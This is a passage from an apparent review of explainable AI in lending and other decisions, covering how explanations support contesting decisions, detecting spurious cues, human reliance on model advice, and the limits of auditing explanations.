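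For the refused applicant, the actual decision was refusal, but the epistemically correct decision was approval, since 70% of people with this profile repay. No one knows the normatively correct decision, because the applicant could be among the 30% who default. If a score of 0.64 is accurate, refusing people who have it is epistemically correct even though most of them would repay. The lender accepted such mistakes when it set its threshold at 0.65.

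These definitions hold lenders to their own aims and thresholds. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside whether the threshold is fair or the aim is good. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than court, and a lender cannot easily dismiss a complaint that it broke its own rule.

They then rank complaints by how strong a case each makes for reversal:

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
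|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision misjudges what the person would do | Evidence the model did not consider |
| Epistemic | The decision is not the one the person's true features warrant | Wrong data; conflict among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides some similar case wrongly | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's probability is off for some similar case | LIME coefficients that conflict with a sound intuition |

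### Why explanations reveal only errors nearby

Explanations are supposed to help people contest decisions by exposing something absurd. In the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan cases, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 by a decision tree that would have approved 1,382. In LIME's explanation, too, asking for more money improved this applicant's chances. Almost anyone would rightly conclude that something is wrong with the tree, which was correct in 68% of test cases, while approving everybody would have been correct in 70%.

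But this doesn't show that the applicant should have got the loan. Perhaps the tree was right to refuse 1,344 and would have been wrong to approve 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between an explanation and an intuition establishes only the two lowest levels in the table, even if the intuition is correct. Their example is a model with one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model's score is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x after that, so it approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75 when it should approve everyone above 0.5.

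- **Counterfactuals** can conflict with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. The model refuses an applicant at 0.20 and approves one at 0.26. Both should get a refusal, so the error is the other person's approval.
- **LIME** can conflict with the intuition that more of a good thing should help. At 0.60 it correctly reports that the score falls as x rises, although the true probability increases. The model's probabilities are wrong there, but it approves everyone within 0.1 of this applicant, as it should.
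- **Anchors** can conflict with the intuition that certain facts are sufficient reason for a decision. An applicant at 0.55 has the anchor "x between 0.25 and 0.75", which leads to approval, whereas being below 0.5 is sufficient reason for refusal. The model is therefore wrong about someone at 0.49, but right about this applicant.

A nearby error gives some reason to look more closely, but Freiesleben and colleagues consider it a very weak signal because most models make mistakes somewhere.

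The loan example shows that the reverse can happen too. The refusal is wrong, even though none of the explanations conflicts with intuition. Each of the refused applicant's faults lowers the score, as one would expect, and the anchor, a low income and a missed payment, sounds like a good reason for refusal.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that do bear on the decision itself. The simplest is an error in the data. If the applicant proves that the missed payment belongs to someone else, the model's score rises to 0.76 and the lender has to approve. This argument assumes the model is correct, but a lender that denied this would cast doubt on its own model. To use this evidence, people need to see the data on file about them and run the model on corrected values.

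The second kind is predictive multiplicity. If 30 of 100 equally well-supported models approve the applicant and 70 refuse, at least 30 models are wrong, whichever decision is correct. A lender that picked one of the 100 at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of deciding this case wrongly. In general, the conflict ratio gives this lower bound on the chance of error.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the conflict ratio can never exceed one half, so the bound alone can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Reversing the refusal requires a further rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. For prisons, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score they get from any of the equally good models. Compared with a single model of the same type, this raised accuracy on the 2019 releases from 64.6% to 71.2%. The share of people wrongly flagged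 fell from 43% to 28%, but the share of returners missed rose from 17% to 31%. Singh and Castillo defend the rule on the grounds that risk assessment in prisons is punitive. If a lender approved everyone whom any of its models would approve, it would pay for the extra defaults itself.

Multiplicity also can't reveal mistakes that all the models share. If the lender fitted every model to loans from a recession, all of them might refuse this applicant, and the conflict ratio would be zero. Developers can also reduce the ratio themselves. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) corrects models so that their predictions disagree less, which loses some accuracy. A low ratio achieved in this way is little evidence of whether the original refusal was right.

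The third kind is evidence about features the model doesn't use. The applicant might show that the payment was late because of a bank's technical fault, or that a relative has guaranteed the loan. Such evidence can count even if the model made no mistake, on the principle that a decision should take account of all the available evidence. But the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant must argue how much it matters, and the two sides end up negotiating.

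Freiesleben and colleagues support this principle with a theorem that, for the best possible models, adding features never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. Their proof works for a threshold of 0.5 but not for thresholds in general. Suppose the lender, with its threshold of 0.65, approves a group of whom 70% repay, and is wrong about 30% of them. A new feature splits the group into equal halves, with repayment rates of 80% and 60%. The lender now refuses the second half, and is wrong about 20% of the first half and 60% of the second, or 40% overall. The principle still holds if we weight mistakes by their cost instead of just counting them. A threshold of 0.65 makes sense only if a default is nearly twice as bad as turning away a good customer, and with that weighting the new feature helps the lender.

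### A lower bar for contesting

Huang and Grote reach a somewhat different view of counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. By that standard, the applicant who would have got the loan by asking for more money has a good case. They also count discrimination as a ground for contesting a decision, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If a counterfactual shows that an employer would have interviewed a rejected candidate if the candidate had been white, that can be enough by itself, even if the model predicted the candidate's performance correctly.

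Even so, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals as lenders and employers now provide them. The same counterfactual can't both help with recourse and reveal discrimination, because recourse depends on things people can change, and discrimination mostly concerns things they can't, such as race or age. Testing each protected characteristic separately isn't enough either. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. With three characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

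Other mistakes are harder to find this way. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. This is reasonable for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows all of this. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She would discover the error only if the bank happened to send a counterfactual about that ratio. Similarly, the applicant with the namesake's missed payment would not discover the error from being told that a higher income would have changed the decision. The bank could much more easily show customers their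 records and ask whether they are right.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a case worker to help them choose. The limit is necessary because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend "what if" access, so the two papers differ more in their standards of proof than in their remedies. Freiesleben and colleagues add that people in the EU arguably already have legal rights to the evidence they describe.

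### Do explanations expose bad models?

Developers can look at many explanations at once, so they might find faults that a single applicant can't. The best-known successes involve spurious cues, which go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. Researchers call reliance on such cues "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually responding to subtle facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that accuracy tests often miss this behaviour because the test data contain the same cues as the training data.

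Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019) examined two image classifiers with excellent test results, using heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. For pictures of horses, one classifier's heatmaps highlighted a tag in the corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

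The other classifier, a neural network, focused on the horse and its rider. But it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was usually plain blue. The heatmaps showed this, but the researchers missed it when they inspected heatmaps one by one for all 20 types of object. They found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most such checks for still going image by image, and proposes statistical tests across whole datasets.

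In the horse case, the heatmaps highlighted a visible object. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested what happens when the person checking a model doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%. They then compared explanations from the two groups of models.

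When the cue was known and visible, attributions and a concept-based method could confirm that a model relied on it. Both did worse with the blurred background. When the cue was unknown, none of the methods reliably distinguished the bad models from the sound ones. Attributions also raised false alarms by highlighting the cue for models that didn't rely on it.

In the same study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. No type of explanation helped them notice the problem unless they were warned about possible cues, and even then only the concept method helped, and only for visible cues. An earlier paper, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), found that attributions can look normal for images unlike anything in a model's training data.

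One reason for these failures is that the cue may not be in the image under inspection. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and a heatmap of such an image couldn't reveal the missing cue. The researchers found it by tracing the mistake back to the most influential training images. This is less of a problem for a credit model, because every application has the same named columns and an analyst can check them all, though someone still has to realise that a column is suspicious.

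Later tests gave mixed results. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues that some explainers may be able to detect unknown cues after all. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), researchers added a white circle to every training picture of sunglasses. Their explainer at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses, and highlighted the circle only after up to five rounds of adjustment to the new model. *Hide and Seek* (2026) made models rely increasingly on an artificial cue and checked whether explanations gave decreasing weight to real concepts in the images. Three variants of an established concept method did not do this consistently across two datasets, while the paper's own method did so on both. Each correlation in that comparison rests on only four points, one for each level of the cue.

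Explanations thus seem better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. That can still be valuable, because some faults don't show in the predictions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for every case in the data, though gender influenced only one of them, so comparing their accuracy on those cases could not have distinguished them. In the refused applicant's case, by contrast, nothing in the model's reasons looks suspicious, and only the repayment records reveal the mistake.

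### Explanation quality and model performance

If bad models produced worse explanations, a low score for explanation quality could at least serve as a warning about the model. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, looked for such a link on 32 datasets. They trained a logistic regression and two tree-based models on each, and explained individual predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time. They rated the models by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the cases it should detect and raises few false alarms. They also compared cases that all three models got right with cases that all three got wrong.

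The link between F1 score and the faithfulness of the explanations was weak and sometimes reversed. The table gives the average faithfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1, for three ranges of F1 score.

| Model's F1 score | Kernel SHAP, all models right | Kernel SHAP, all models wrong | LIME, all models right | LIME, all models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| 70–75% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
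| 95–100% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Kernel SHAP's explanations were about half as faithful for the best models as for the worst, and changed more when the researchers slightly altered the input. LIME's explanations became more faithful as the models improved, but from a very low base. Feature ablation usually scored above 0.8 on the faithfulness test, which isn't surprising, because the test also works by removing features.

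Pereira and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to the datasets rather than the models. Each range of F1 scores contains different datasets, and those with high scores tended to have more complex explanations, spread over more features. The set-up probably made this worse, because LIME and Kernel SHAP used 200 samples per explanation whether a dataset had 4 features or 1,776, and 200 samples are too few to estimate 1,776 separate attributions reliably. The study therefore doesn't establish that improving a model makes its explanations less faithful. But it gives lenders no reason to treat a faithful explanation as a sign of a correct prediction. Among the best models, LIME's explanations were twice as faithful for the cases every model got wrong as for those every model got right.

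## Whether explanations help people judge when to rely on a model

A faithful explanation might help a person notice a model's individual mistakes, even though it doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct. Suppose the lender has a loan officer review each of the model's recommendations. Appropriate reliance means that the officer follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. The AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, but that oversight can't correct a model's mistakes without appropriate reliance.

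### Why trust and agreement don't measure it

Reliance on a model is a behaviour, and it is only loosely linked to trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, participants' trust in the system accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it.

Counting how often people agree with the model doesn't show whether they know when to rely on it, either. Suppose three loan officers each review the same 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

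| Officer | Follows right advice | Rejects right advice | Follows wrong advice | Rejects wrong advice | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 70% | 62 |
| Trusting | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 74 |
| Discerning | 68 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 70% | 86 |

The trusting officer follows 90% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice, and so can't tell them apart. This officer still makes 12 more right decisions than the sceptical one, because the model is usually right. Approving every recommendation unread would have produced 80 right decisions. The discerning officer agrees with the model as often as the sceptical one does but makes 24 more right decisions.

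*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they distinguish one case from another. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) consider people who decide alone before seeing the advice. They measure how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. An explanation can raise one rate and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), more people adopted correct advice when explanations included examples than when they listed features, but people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

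Some experiments can't measure appropriate reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct, so a participant who followed it blindly would have got a perfect score.

### The early experiments

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations made people working with an AI more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI would usually have done better alone. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%.

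For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of beer and book reviews, which participants had to classify as positive or negative, and on 65% of reasoning questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or a short written argument. Each condition had about 100 participants.

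On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence figure and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

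*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see a model's formula. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. People who saw a formula with two features were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model whose formula was hidden.

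In one experiment, a model predicted far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula, including the amount added per bathroom, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Judging from the test statistics, the difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in this experiment and 0.3 in a repeat with lower prices.

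Professionals might be better at spotting a model's faults. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

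Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the models added or took away.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, the heatmaps' small benefit could have been due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left a loss of about 4 points from the biased model.

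These heatmaps matched what the model did. The model had learned to recognise age, and the heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should let a reader find the fault, and many of these readers had medical training. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it. A heatmap only marks a place on the image, so the reader has to work out that highlighted bones mean the model has judged the patient to be old.

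### What newer trials and meta-analyses add

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the AI without explanations (95% confidence interval: 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, explanations added about one percentage point.

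Even this may be too high, because the gain was only 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, with effects of 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag measured performance rather than appropriate reliance, so some of the gain could come from people behaving more like the trusting officer.

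Experts show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Language models can now write explanations in prose, which might suit lay readers better than heatmaps or lists of numbers. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested such explanations with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars but weren't dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 German advertisements were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only an overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on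 the photographs and on the technical specifications. Half of each group also got a short explanation written by the model with every verdict.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Three verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Three verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

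Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the share of right decisions, and explanations raised that share. But the two middle columns show that people mostly agreed with the AI more often. The researchers acknowledge this, and found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Following all the advice would have led to 75% right decisions, more than any group achieved.

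The separate verdicts had a similar effect. Participants followed the AI more when they saw its photo and specification verdicts agree, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the advertisements so that it was equally accurate either way. Seeing the verdicts disagree didn't make participants more careful.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people predictions alone with adding explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed the accuracy of people's decisions. People followed the AI more often when the explanation was neutral or mildly persuasive, but the effect tapered off when it was extremely persuasive, perhaps because they noticed the attempt to persuade them.

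Findings in the wider literature are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Explanations and other interventions improved it in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Only two of the experiments used people with expertise in the subject or in AI, so the review provides little evidence about professionals.

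### Why explanations persuade people

One likely cause is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which even wrong explanations from other people persuaded listeners. Plausible text may have the same effect, since according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), readers of long written explanations tend to believe those that sound plausible without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

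Checking also takes effort. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, only 5% said they used the explanations to check its reasoning, while 9% said they used them to skim the text faster. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites research that links greater over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. In the apartment experiments, the people who were given the full eight-feature formula had the most information and made the worst estimates.

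But even a diligent reader may have nothing to check the model's answer against. The loan officer learns that the missed payment accounts for −0.16 of the score, but can't tell from attributions whether the model is badly calibrated. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of texts. The explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have, so there was little reason to expect better decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim independently than on whether they get an explanation.

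This third cause seems the most fundamental. Shorter explanations and more careful readers would reduce the other two, but the loan officer would still need evidence about who repays.

### When explanations help, and what else might

Explanations help more when they give people information they can use. The same reanalysis found that all three types of explanation made people more accurate at spotting deceptive texts, a task on which people alone can be little better than chance. Mishra and colleagues report that in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, attributions led people to accept more correct advice but not more wrong advice. They also cite a study in which contradictions within an explanation, which a reader can find without knowing the right answer, made people rely less on wrong answers specifically.

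The loan officer has a similar opportunity if the explanation includes the missed payment and the applicant has brought proof that it belongs to someone else with the same name.

A simpler option is to show how confident the model is. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, this worked as well as showing both confidence and an explanation. But the confidence scores must be well calibrated, and the researchers had to correct their own model's scores before using them. If the lender's model gives a group of applicants a 50% chance of repaying and 70% of them repay, showing the 50% passes the model's error on to the user.

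Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and making the case for the alternative too when it was low. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer, and people were no more accurate overall.

Asking people for their own judgement first may make them look at the case more carefully. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who couldn't. But people also had their own first guess in front of them when they made their final estimates, instead of their guess about the model's output, and that number may have influenced them. Designs that make it harder to accept advice immediately, known as cognitive forcing, reduce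 over-reliance but demand more effort, according to Mishra and colleagues.

The fourth apartment experiment gives clearer evidence that warnings help. Some of its 800 participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's inflated price than participants who saw no warning, by about a third of a standard deviation, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a significant disadvantage. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A lender would need a separate program to detect unusual applicants, and that program would miss cases that look ordinary, like the refused applicant's.

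In *Show me the evidence*, participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to trust it more, while those who used the evidence behind its answers more tended to trust it less. This doesn't prove that evidence makes people sceptical, because distrust may have led them to check the evidence, as one participant reported: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

### People who receive decisions

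Most participants in these experiments were lay people, but they acted as the decision-maker. A refused applicant can't overrule the lender, so the equivalent of appropriate reliance would be to contest wrong refusals and accept correct ones. None of the experiments above measured whether people did this.

*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the applicant's position. The researchers showed 750 healthy people a video of a medical chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a less familiar disease of the arteries. Each diagnosis came with one of three kinds of explanation or with none. For migraine, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to people's trust (p = 0.65), and for temporal arteritis the difference was marginal (p = 0.09). The researchers conclude that explanations matter more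 when people know less about the subject. That is plausible, but the marginal result is weak evidence for it, and the study measured trust rather than whether people would question a wrong diagnosis.

People's preferences among explanations are a poor guide to which ones help them. The medical imaging review describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but in Haag's meta-analysis, counterfactuals didn't measurably improve performance. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 53% of participants found expert-written explanations of beer reviews useful, compared with 38% for the AI's explanations, but the expert-written ones didn't make participants significantly more accurate.

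Unlike the loan officer, refused applicants know their own history and can recognise errors in the record. But if they respond to fluent prose as the car buyers did, a well-written letter would lead fewer of them to contest a refusal, whether or not the refusal was right. The lender might then take the drop in complaints as proof that its explanations work.

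## Whether outsiders can check an explanation

The lender that refuses the applicant chooses the prediction model, the explainer and its settings, and writes the letter. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) calls the lender the explanation provider and the applicant the explanation recipient. Their interests differ because the applicant may want to show that the refusal was mistaken or discriminatory, and a revealing explanation could be used as evidence against the lender.

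Researchers have built models that make discriminatory decisions but give explanations that look harmless, according to the survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model is fair.

### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it wants its explanations to be as helpful as possible. A bank and a customer who wants to contest a refusal have no such common goal. For adversarial settings, the argument runs roughly as follows:

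1. An explanation helps someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true.
2. A lender that expects its explanation to be used against it has no incentive to give a revealing one.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so many different explanations are defensible.
4. The lender's own choices determine which of these the applicant receives.
5. An outsider can't prove that the lender should have chosen differently.

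The lender can therefore pick a defensible explanation that suits it, and the applicant has no good way to challenge the choice.

Experiments by Bordt and colleagues support the claim that a prediction can have many defensible explanations. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a gradient-boosted model also worked for a logistic regression of similar accuracy. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while a random forest that was about as accurate had none. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference from one group to everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

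The claim applies better to attributions than to counterfactuals. Each of the hundred counterfactuals is a true statement about one model, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it. But the lender can choose which ones to leave out, as when its letter mentions only the high card use.

The claim about incentives is also open to question. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) points out that organisations have long-term reasons to keep people's trust, such as retaining customers and avoiding disputes. Bordt and colleagues accept that a provider has a reason to be truthful if the exchange continues and the recipient can test what they are told. But many people apply to a lender only once, and some statements are much easier to test than others. For example, an applicant who pays down a credit card on the lender's advice and is refused again knows that the advice was bad, but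 the same applicant could not test a statement that low income accounted for −0.10 of the score.

Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't cover every use of explainers. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) answers critics who call such explanations shallow or misleading. The two positions are compatible because Bordt and colleagues regard medical diagnosis as partly cooperative.

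### Testing the decisions instead

Bordt and colleagues also argue that anyone able to check the explanations no longer needs them. An examiner has to run the model to find out whether an explanation matches it, and can then test the model directly, for example by comparing its approval rates for men and women on independently chosen data. With the source code and training data as well, the examiner could rule out a tampered explainer, but still couldn't show that the lender's settings were wrong.

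*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) argues that tests of predictions can miss a bad model. It compares a reliable model with a compromised one that is equally accurate and well calibrated before deployment. Testing their explanations reveals a difference, as does measuring their accuracy in use. Popoola and Sheppard describe a model that approves two applicants who are identical except for their protected group, but counts debt more heavily against one of them. Comparing approval rates might not reveal this unequal treatment.

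Both examples show that summary statistics aren't enough. But an examiner who could change each applicant's debt and rerun the model would soon discover the unequal treatment. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can resemble explainers, but they think it matters that the examiner designs and runs them. The disagreement is therefore partly about who should operate the explainer.

### How many cases an audit needs

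Sometimes outsiders can't run the model. A consumer group, for example, might have only the decisions and explanations its members received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves how many of these an auditor would need.

The result covers explanations that consist of a region around a person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. The refused applicant's anchor is one example. Its region contains everyone with a low income and a missed payment, and its rule is that the lender refuses them. LIME's linear formula is another, with a small neighbourhood as the region. Shapley values have no such region, so the result doesn't cover them.

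The auditor receives a random sample of people, with each person's features, decision and explanation, but can't choose the people or ask further questions. An explanation's local loss is the share of people in its region for whom its rule and the model disagree. The auditor has to estimate how many people received an explanation with a local loss above some threshold, such as 10%.

The auditor would check the applicant's anchor by finding other people with both faults and counting how many got the loan. If all eight profiles are equally common, a quarter of the sample has both faults, so 200 cases would include about 50 such people. With 50 people, the auditor could estimate an error rate of 10% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If an anchor has more conditions, fewer people meet them all. The table assumes that half of all people meet each condition, independently of the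 others.

| Conditions in the anchor | People in its region | Cases needed to find 50 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 200 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | about 52 million |
| 30 | 1 in about 1.1 billion | about 54 billion |

The auditor can estimate the average local loss from a smaller sample by pooling one or two cases from each of many regions. If everyone's explanation has 20 conditions, a sample of about 10,000 people contains some 50 pairs who share a region. But an average loss of 10% could mean that everyone's explanation is slightly inaccurate, or that one person in ten received a completely false one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose their measure to distinguish these situations, and pooling does very little to help estimate it.

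Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and ε the error the auditor will tolerate. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases n satisfies

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. Because ε is small, the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, so no method can do much better in the worst case. Many real models may be easier to audit than the worst one, but an auditor who doesn't trust the lender can't assume that.

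Having many features tends to make the regions small, even if the lender is honest. In one of the paper's examples, people with d features lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. A linear explanation for someone on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region, or its region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population. That limit is one person in nine for three features, and less than one in a billion for 20. An explainer has to shrink the region to be accurate, which makes the explanation harder to verify.

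Anchors for tables with few features can still be audited. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations in the high-dimensional settings typical of modern machine learning. They add that even a successful audit wouldn't be enough for trust, because explanations that match the model can still mislead.

An auditor who can choose the inputs has a much easier task. To check an anchor with 20 conditions, the auditor could invent 50 applicants who meet all of them and differ in other ways. This would take 50 runs of the model instead of 52 million cases. The invented applicants would have to resemble real ones, and the answers would have to come from the model that makes the real decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that greater access could overcome the problem, but leave open what kind of access an auditor needs.

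### What each remedy proves

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor runs or inspects the model | Whether explanations match the model, and how the model treats different groups | Whether the same model decides real cases, and whether the lender's settings were reasonable |
| A regulator fixes the explainer and its settings | That the lender had no choice of method, if it followed the rule | Whether the lender followed the rule, whether the method is faithful, and why the lender chose this model |
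| The applicant asks a few "what if" questions | Which of the tested changes would alter this decision | Patterns across applicants, and whether the answers come from the model that decided |
| The lender supplies a cryptographic proof | That it computed the explanation as promised, from the model it committed to | Whether the method is faithful, and whether the model and data are sound |

Lenders may resist giving auditors access because they regard their models as trade secrets. Auditors also need staff and time to examine a system that a large team has built. Better tools may help with part of this work. *Verified SHAP* (2026) provides provable bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks, which an auditor could compare with the values a lender reports. The bounds depend on a reference group, so someone has to choose an appropriate one.

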